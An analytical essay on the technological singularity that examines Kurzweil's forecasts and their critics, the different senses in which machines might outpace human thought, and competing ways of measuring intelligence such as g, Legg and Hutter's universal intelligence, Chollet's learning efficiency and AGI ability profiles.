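Vinge thought people might become superhuman by joining with machines, and Kurzweil sees this as the main way it will happen. In 2005 he predicted that billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay fixed while the machine part at least doubled in power every year, so that it would predominate in the 2030s.

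In Kurzweil's 2024 book, the central step toward the singularity is a link between the upper layers of the brain's cortex and computers in the cloud, which he expects in the 2030s. He writes that AI will then be "an extension of ourselves" instead of a competitor. The machine part of the mind would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds many millions of times.

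Kurzweil asks whether progress must stop speeding up once people cannot think fast enough to keep up. He answers that people will clearly fall behind, but only if they refuse enhancement. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use it partly to make themselves more intelligent. Once they were a million times more intelligent and faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

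If enhanced thought counts as human, the singularity could arrive while human thought still outpaces artificial intelligence, as with Vinge's enhanced humans. If only unaided thought counts, human thought loses its lead around 2029, about sixteen years too early to mark the singularity Kurzweil predicts for 2045.

Kurzweil's optimism about the merger rests partly on how he uses the word "human". When the machine part of a mind has a thousand times the capacity of the biological part, the brain supplies about 0.1 per cent of the total. Kurzweil still calls such a mind human because human civilisation produced it. He writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", a definition under which no machine could overtake humanity.

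Engineers could also run the same hardware without a brain attached, and an independent AI would not have to wait for slow neurons. Cheaper computing would help both the enhanced people and the independent machines, so it gives no reason to expect the people to keep up.

### A curve with no special moment

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite, despite the name "singularity", but become so extreme that the curve would look vertical, at least to unenhanced people.

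Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, replied that an exponential curve always looks vertical at its end. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium, he argues that this is an illusion created by the chart. If someone extends the curve by ten years and redraws it, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the new end looks vertical instead. He concludes that the singularity will always be near but never arrive.

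Modis made a similar criticism of the "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's name for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He drew one exponential curve at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the knee, but in 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

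Kelly found the same problem in the plot of milestones. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its straight line to the present day, which put the singularity at that moment. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. This happens because the horizontal axis measures time back from the present. If each gap between milestones is half the time remaining until the date of the chart, the milestones fall eight, four, two and one million years before that date, and so on. They crowd together without limit as they approach the date, whichever date the author chose.

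In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line when the time axis is linear but not when it is logarithmic, and that the plots show only that evolution and technology have accelerated. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it also means that the plot, which Kurzweil titled "Countdown to Singularity", can't be used to find the date.

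Otherwise he conceded most of Kelly's point, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He explained that his metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. But he held that smooth growth can still have explosive consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, changed the world.

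Kurzweil is right about this, but in his example the important moment depends on the size of a lake as well as the growth curve. In his 2005 parable, lily pads double in number every few days. The lake's owner goes on holiday when they cover less than one per cent of it, and returns after seven doublings to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Dating a singularity requires a similar limit, and Kurzweil's factor of a billion is not an obvious one. The parity criterion has the advantage that human-level intelligence stays fixed however the chart is drawn, but machines will not necessarily transform the world when they reach it.

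Kelly also argued that people cannot see a great transition while they are living through it. He imagined a caveman telling his friends round the fire that they are using words, and the friends not understanding what he means. Language probably did arrive too gradually for anyone to notice, but Kelly's claim is not true of every transition, since people recognised the importance of the atomic bomb within days of its first use. If he is right about AI, nobody will be able to date the singularity until well after it has happened.

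### S-curves and the complexity brake

Modis also doubted that exponential growth would last. Growth in a limited environment usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, slows after its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, and for rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He denies that it applies to computing as a whole, arguing that a new technology took over each time an old one neared its limit, and that the successive S-curves added up to continuing exponential growth. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would continue the trend.

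The record since 2005 does not clearly support either side. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, so no ceiling had stopped the growth. But doubling every year, the rate he gave in 2005, would have produced a gain of about 262,000 times over those eighteen years. The actual gain fits the doubling time of about sixteen months that he now gives. The growth rate has therefore fallen slightly, although his double-exponential model requires it to rise.

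He nonetheless writes that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity". His 2005 calculation does not support this. Its last thirty doublings, at sixteen months each, would take forty years and end in the early 2070s, even if $1,000 bought 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Higher spending on computers could make up part of the difference, but in the 2005 calculation he held spending steady at a trillion dollars a year.

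Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought that software would be the obstacle. In a 2011 essay with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, he described a "complexity brake". As researchers study a natural system such as the brain more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, which makes it harder to understand the system further. Kurzweil, by contrast, thought that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, that working models would soon follow the data, and that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

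According to AI Impacts, the rate of progress in understanding is a central disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators. It adds that Kurzweil argues that software will develop fast but does not compare its speed with that of hardware, so he has not shown that software will be ready in time.

Kurzweil had already argued in his 2006 reply to Kelly that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. He reasoned that the human genome contains the design and, after compression, holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes of information. But the size of the genome limits only the length of the instructions. A short computer program can behave in ways that take years to understand, and a growing brain also takes in a great deal of information from its surroundings.

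As of October 2026, Allen looks right about neuroscience, because nobody has working models of all the brain's regions. But AI has advanced anyway, because engineers trained large neural networks on text and other data without first working out how the brain performs the same tasks. Kurzweil had described this route in 2001, writing that engineers could train neural networks to understand language and then have computers read the world's literature. He considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario", but his forecast for AI did not depend on it.

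### The forecasts since 2005

Kurzweil has changed his dates very little. In 2001 he projected that $1,000 of computing would match all human brains in about 2049, and in 2005 he moved this to the mid-2040s. Since then he has kept 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. An undated Fortune article gives 2027 as the year he expects computers to surpass human intelligence, but Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date".

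Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 has changed. In 2005 he based the date on his expectation that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In 2024 he defined the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and multiply their own computing power by millions. The 2005 calculation was about hardware, so it cannot show that this change in individual people will happen by 2045.

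Futurism also reports that Kurzweil claims 86 per cent accuracy for 147 predictions made since the 1990s. He scored the predictions himself, and the percentage depends on how generously he interpreted each one and how many were easy.

Kurzweil's forecasts about computing have been fairly accurate. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. In 2001 he predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, a prediction that was only a few years too early. His forecast for personal computers, which he expected to match the brain's raw capacity by about 2020, was less accurate.

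Kurzweil's forecasts about biology and nanotechnology have been inaccurate. In 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019, and no country has come close. In 2003 the biologist James Watson said that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought it would take only five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking one gene. Effective weight-loss drugs did arrive later, but they work mainly by reducing appetite. He also expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, with cheap table-top devices that could make almost any product, but no such device is close to being built.

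Kurzweil's record favours his 2029 forecast of human-level AI over his 2045 forecast that humans will merge with AI. Human-level AI depends mostly on computing and software, where he has usually been right or a few years early. The merger also depends on brain implants far beyond any that exist today, which are the kind of technology he has most often been wrong about.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has three years left to come true, and it is far more plausible now than it seemed in 2005, when many critics thought his timeline too optimistic. The leading AI systems converse fluently and do expert work in mathematics and programming, though their abilities remain uneven. Kurzweil has a bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and he describes its rules as much harder than those of other versions of the Turing test.

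Kurzweil argues that by the time a machine can pass as human in every respect and win the bet, it will be far better than the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide some of its abilities, because solving every mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. He therefore expects that in 2029 machines will catch up in the last skills where people still lead, having already overtaken them in most others.

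## What it means for machines to outpace human thought

Kurzweil expects machines to overtake people one skill at a time, but "overtake" can mean several things. Vinge looked for a mind better than any person's, while Kurzweil counted calculations per second and asked whether unenhanced people could still follow technical progress. "Outpace" has at least five readings:

- Speed: a machine gets through a single line of thought in less time than a person.
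- Total output: many copies of a machine, working side by side, do more intellectual work than people do.
- Quality: a machine's best idea is better than any person's best idea.
- Rate of improvement: machines gain ability faster than people do, whatever level each has reached.
- Comprehension: people can no longer follow or check what machines produce.

A machine can be ahead of human thought in one sense of "outpace" and far behind in another, so parity has no single date until someone chooses which sense to use.

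### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in a 2014 book. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present cognitive system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

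All three forms of superintelligence are well above parity with humans. A machine that thinks 10% faster than a person outpaces that person in speed, but it is nowhere near a speed superintelligence.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A very fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and treats artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as equivalent, because a general AI could achieve all three forms. But a system that could become superintelligent may need years and a lot of hardware to do so, and that delay affects when the singularity can be said to occur.

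The line between speed and quality is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. In principle, a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand. At one step per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years, so a large enough gap in speed puts some tasks out of human reach in practice. But greater speed does not necessarily make up for lower quality of thought. The person working by hand is following instructions that somebody else had to think of, and Vinge's example of the speeded-up dog was meant to show the same limit.

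### Signal speed and thinking speed

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil compares the speeds of signals. Machines can send them at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, while the electrochemical signals in a mammal's brain travel at about 100 metres per second, a ratio of three million to one. Other writers give different ratios because they compare different parts. Bostrom wrote on the website Edge that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) puts microprocessors at a million to a billion times the speed of neurons and concludes that, "all else being equal", AIs could think at least a million times faster than people.

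The time a problem takes depends on how many steps must happen in sequence as well as how long each step lasts. A machine whose steps are three million times shorter than a brain's is no faster if it needs three million times as many. The brain needs few successive steps because it does so much at once, through about a hundred trillion connections. A person can recognise a face in roughly half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neurons to fire one after another.

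The ratios of machine speed to human speed are much smaller when measured over whole tasks, and they vary with the task. An AI system that writes forty words a second is fifteen times as fast as a narrator who speaks 160 words a minute. The same system could be thousands of times faster than a person at reading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that current language models can take in several books in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for one book of 100,000 words.

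*From AGI to ASI* distinguishes two ways of using more computing power to speed up a machine's thinking. Engineers can run successive steps faster or run more steps in parallel. Running steps in parallel speeds up a search through a million documents much more than a proof in which every line depends on the one before.

Thinking is also only part of most intellectual work. In *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, Chen (2023) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed does equal nearly six years of thinking time, but the estimate holds only for a thesis that needs no experiments. If a year's project is nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for cells to grow, even an infinitely fast mind would finish it only four times as fast.

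In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent. It does not seem to be if nothing depends on how long the answers take. But Hutter points out that a faster agent can reason more before it has to act, so it makes better decisions when the world around it does not speed up too. If intelligence has an upper limit, as chess skill does in perfect play, minds that have reached it can differ only in speed and in the information available to them.

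### Ten bits a second

A different approach is to measure how quickly people turn information into behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews nearly a century of such measurements and estimates the rate at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of possibilities.

Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each new letter adds only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. How hard the fingers strike doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

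The fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks where taking in information is separate from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

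Human senses gather about a billion bits per second, but behaviour uses only about ten. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained this gap. They expect that once the last human driver retires, machines with "cognition at kilobits/s" will take over the roads, and people will keep off them as snails should keep off highways.

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average of results that differ by a factor of ten. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They put English narration at 13 bits per second, but the list also includes a study of speech in 17 languages that found 39. Part of that difference probably arises because the calculations remove different amounts of a language's predictability. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford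 and colleagues, 2016) measured a narrower ability, selecting and prioritising information. The study varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second.

The estimate also leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

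It is less clear whether thought runs faster inside the head than behaviour reveals. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a much richer inner life an illusion, and predict that even with a brain implant, Elon Musk would communicate at only about 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, replies that the existing measurements all come from people acting through their bodies, so the size of any faster inner stream "remains an empirical question". The cube and card results make a very fast inner stream less likely, at least for tasks that need attention, though those players also had to move to show what they had learned.

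The parity criterion's most serious limitation is that bits don't measure the quality of thought. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that information theory deals with the whole set of possible messages, while the study of cognition is concerned with the particular message received. A typist copying Einstein's first paper on relativity may work at the same bit rate as one copying a letter from a bank. If bits per second were the test, machines would have outpaced human thought decades ago. An office photocopier copying sixty pages a minute, at 300 words a page, reproduces text at 1,500 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method, which is 150 times the human rate.

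### A calculator, a chess engine, a crowd and a genius

The same mind or machine can rank differently on speed, output, quality and comprehension. The table compares each of four cases with one competent professional in the same field.

| | Faster line of thought? | More total output? | Better best work? | Can other experts check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, in arithmetic | Yes, in arithmetic | No, the same answers sooner | Yes |
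| Chess engine | Yes, in chess | Yes, in chess | Yes, in chess | The result, but not always the reason for a move |
| A thousand average researchers | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, but no one person can check it all |
| A slow genius | No | No | Yes | Usually, given time |

Being faster than people at one task is not enough for the singularity, since nobody thinks the pocket calculator brought it about. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls a system of this kind a "savant", meaning that it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. A program that predicts how proteins fold is a far more complicated savant. A chess engine is also a savant, although it has a better claim to outpace human thought because it finds moves that the best players would miss however long they had.

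AI's greatest advantage over people may be in total output, which is one way to judge whether machines outpace human thought. A university needs decades to produce a thousand researchers, while engineers could copy a single machine researcher a thousand times. *From AGI to ASI* points out that they could copy its memory as well as its program. The copies could also share what they learned without putting it into words. But identical copies are likely to have the same blind spots, whereas people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches.

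It is also unclear how much a thousand average minds can achieve together. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the Internet, where a person running ten times faster would take a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little faster than one. In the comments, one reader claimed to have found that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. On those figures, extra researchers add almost nothing. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, attributed the decline to harder problems instead. He had done one of the easy experiments himself, and each one after it was much harder. If he is right, the extra researchers are needed just to maintain the old rate of discovery. The first reader's data were unpublished, and any list of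 great advances can include only a limited number per century, so the claimed fall may be partly an artefact.

Chess offers a clearer test. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played a game over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. He won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game. The crowd clearly played much better than its average member would have alone, but it still lost to a single stronger player.

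In the opposite case, a mind is slow but brilliant. Andrew Wiles worked for seven years before he announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993. A busy average mathematician would have worked faster and produced more. *Building Safer AGI* notes that an AI with limited hardware could think at human speed and still be a quality superintelligence. If such a machine spent ten years on one theory that no person could have found, it would be slower than people but would still meet Vinge's requirement of a mind better than any human one.

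Quality is therefore the reading closest to what Vinge meant by the singularity, but it is also the hardest to measure. Ten times the speed or ten times as many copies has a clear meaning, while nobody can say what ten times the quality would be. Bostrom wrote for Edge that advantages in quality are harder to predict than advantages in processing power, and that they may matter more.

### Drawing level is not the start of a runaway

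"Outpace" often compares rates, so a runner who is behind can outpace the leader. If human ability stands at 100 and gains 1 a year, while machine ability stands at 20 and gains 10, machines are outpacing humans in this sense even though they are still behind.

| Year | Humans | Machines | Machines' yearly gain, as a share of their level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 105 | 70 | 14% |
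| 8.9 | 108.9 | 108.9 | 9% |
| 20 | 120 | 220 | 5% |
| 50 | 150 | 520 | 2% |

If machines start with a fifth of human ability, 80 points behind, and close the gap by 9 points a year, they catch up after 80/9, or about 8.9, years. If "outpace" refers to the rate of improvement, human thought no longer outpaces AI from the first day, but if it refers to the level of ability, that happens only when the machines catch up.

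The machines gain 10 points in the year before the lines cross and 10 in the year after. Each gain is a smaller share of their own level than the last, and they never become ten times as capable as people. Crossing is therefore not sufficient for a runaway, which would require a further condition, such as more capable machines making larger gains.

Machines have already overtaken people at chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997, and engines have since become far stronger than any human player. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* predicts that machines will usually outcompete people at a task soon after reaching the human level. But programmers kept improving chess engines by ordinary means, and playing better chess did not make an engine any better at designing its successor.

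One side can also be at a higher level while the other improves faster. If machines stood at 120 and gained 1 a year while humans stood at 100 and gained 2, the machines would be ahead, but humans would catch up in twenty years.

Machines have outpaced human thought since the first computers if only the rate of improvement counts. Kurzweil compares the growth of the brain in the most advanced mammals, about a cubic inch every hundred thousand years, with computing capacity that doubles every year. He grants that neither brain size nor computing capacity is the same as intelligence. The comparison also understates human progress, which has come mainly through writing, schools and tools, all of which change much faster than brains. The rate of improvement can't be the only criterion for parity, because a machine that has only just learned to add can be improving very fast.

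### When people can no longer follow

Comprehension differs from the other readings because it compares machine work with what people can understand, regardless of the work's quality. People can fall behind simply because machines produce so much. A system that writes forty words a second produces about 3.5 million words a day, while a person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000. Keeping up with one copy of the system would take 29 full-time readers, even if the text were simple and mostly wrong.

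Scientists already lose track of one another's work. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggested that this is because each researcher can read only so many papers, and most of that limited attention goes to a few authors. Failing to keep up with all the work in a field is therefore weak evidence that a greater mind has arrived.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone may need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but only seconds to confirm that 89 and 97 do. A mathematician can likewise check a proof that they could never have found, and a simple program can check one written in a formal language, although a person still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. People could therefore fall far behind machines in quality of thought and still be able to verify much of the machines' work.

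Some kinds of work are harder to check than others. Nobody can quickly verify a thirty-year economic plan, because the evidence arrives too late. A chess engine's move may be sound for reasons that become clear only twenty moves later. Where checking is slow, people have to rely on the machine's record, as a patient relies on a surgeon's. People will therefore lose the ability to understand machines' work in some fields long before others.

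### Who stands for human thought

The date of parity also depends on which humans the machine must match. Bostrom compares superintelligence with "the best human brains" in each field, a much higher standard than the average person. *Human ≠ AGI* considers a still higher standard, arguing that one AI that combined the skills of many people would outperform any single person on average, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole".

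The choice of human benchmark can greatly change the date. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the average person starts at 100, the best expert at 200 and a large research institution at 1,000, and that each gains 1 a year. Machines that start at 20 and gain 10 a year pass the average person after 8.9 years and the expert after 20, but need about 109 years to pass the institution. If machine ability doubled at regular intervals instead, the choice would matter much less, because going from 100 to 1,000 takes only about 3.3 doublings. The same reasoning applies to Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power.

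An institution can also be more intelligent than a person without reacting any faster. *Superintelligence 5* imagines someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target. The employee who tries to stop the thief reacts no faster than anyone else would. The company's greater intelligence went into hiring that employee and writing the procedures, which may have taken months or years. A machine could easily react faster than a company and still be far worse at planning.

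The last candidate is a person using AI. They can always give the machine's answer unchanged, so they can fall behind the machine only by causing delay or by overruling it when it is right. AI can therefore never get far ahead of people who use it well, except where speed is decisive. A tie is still possible, and would mean that the human partner no longer improves the result.

Kasparov tried this kind of partnership after losing to Deep Blue. He promoted a form of chess in which each player consults an engine before choosing a move. For some years, a good player with an engine could beat an engine alone. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner probably adds very little. Chess engines therefore overtook the best unaided player years before they made the human partner unnecessary.

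## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Chess players know roughly when engines overtook people because games show who is better. The parity criterion needs a similar way to compare thought in general, one that ranks any machine as better than, worse than or equal to a person. Without it, nobody can say that human thought no longer outpaces artificial intelligence.

Claims of explosive growth, such as that machine intelligence doubled last year or gained more this year than last, require measuring the gaps between AI systems as well as ranking them. Finishing positions in a race show who came first but not by how much. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes two problems. Researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence by which to rank AI systems, and even if they agreed on a ranking, they would not know what numbers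 to attach to it. He thinks far fewer people have noticed the second problem.

### The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at completing patterns. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores, they extract a single general factor, known as g.

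The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human cognitive abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls the theory the dominant empirical framework for human intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from this tradition and mentions more than 80 narrow ones.

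IQ tests place people on a single scale, but the scale mainly shows rank. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and assign the other scores by comparing people with a large sample. An IQ of 130 means that about 2 per cent of people score higher, not that the person is 30 per cent more intelligent than average.

The general factor describes how scores vary among people, whose brains share the same basic design, and the pattern may not hold for machines. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) gives chess as an example. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that chess required the full range of rational thought, and the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities involved. People use those abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won by searching through moves and could do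 nothing else. Its skill at chess was therefore not evidence of any other ability.

Chollet also objects that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since a test nobody could pass would be pointless. He compares g to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate and a general fitness factor would emerge. But a very fit person could not survive on Venus, and human fitness is general only across the activities that suit human bodies. He thinks the mind is similar. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

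AI systems may have a general factor of their own. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies which found that the capabilities of various AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. Such a factor could rank AI systems against one another, but not necessarily against people, because AI systems differ from each other for different reasons than people do.

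### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

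- Υ(π), the universal intelligence of the agent π, is the score. An agent is anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or an exam, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
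- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one of 30 bits about a billionth.

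The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, so an equal share for each would be zero. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

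Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a tiny weight because it is a complex environment, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the highest reward after each observation, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

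In principle, the formula provides everything the parity criterion lacks. It gives every possible agent, human or machine, a number, and differences between the numbers represent differences in expected reward. But no agent can score above 1, because no reward total exceeds 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Universal intelligence therefore cannot grow exponentially forever, let alone become infinite. Even a dramatic intelligence explosion would appear on this scale as scores approaching an upper limit.

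Nobody can work out the score exactly for a person or a machine, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

The weights also depend partly on the choice of computer, since a program's length varies with the computer it is written for. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers changes each complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable machine. Even so, 20 extra bits make an environment's weight about a million times smaller. If one agent is better in some environments and a second agent is better in others, a change of computer could reverse their ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments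 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, there is little reason to prefer these weights to any others.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Legg and Hutter discuss an old disagreement about whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult can do more. Chollet's view favors the child, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

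On this view skill is only a product of intelligence, and engineers can achieve it in two other ways. They can build the knowledge in, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or supply almost unlimited training data. Chollet's example of the second is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

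Suppose two systems start with no knowledge of a game and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Machines could therefore outperform people at every task tested and still be less intelligent in his sense, if each skill had taken them thousands of lifetimes of practice. Anyone who adopts his definition will probably conclude that machines reach parity with people later than someone who looks only at results would.

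Chollet's definition doesn't provide a universal scale either, and he doesn't claim that it does. He describes general intelligence as a spectrum tied to a particular range of tasks, and says that valuing one range over another is entirely subjective. Efficiency also depends on which inputs an evaluator counts. Ord lists training data, built-in knowledge, and the computing power used in training and in answering as possibilities. A machine that needs few examples but a lot of computing power would rank high if the evaluator counted data and low if the evaluator counted computing power.

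Chollet put the idea into practice with ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made up of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. That doubt seems right, since a brilliant scientist who could no longer learn anything new would still be intelligent in the ordinary sense.

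### Profiles of separate abilities

Some recent definitions of AGI start from a list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They use ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

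OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 on this test, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from one session to the next. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, so the totals illustrate the method but provide little information about current AI.

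Adding up the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 per cent on speed would gain 9 points towards AGI even if it could remember nothing. Fourati recalculated the two totals with averages that penalise uneven profiles, starting from 58 for GPT-5, one point higher than the published total.

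| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (penalises weak abilities) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (penalises them more) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's own measure, averaged over a range of penalties | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 is thus more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how the same ten scores are combined. Even the 16 is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number is used.

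The choice of average also affects how fast progress appears. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

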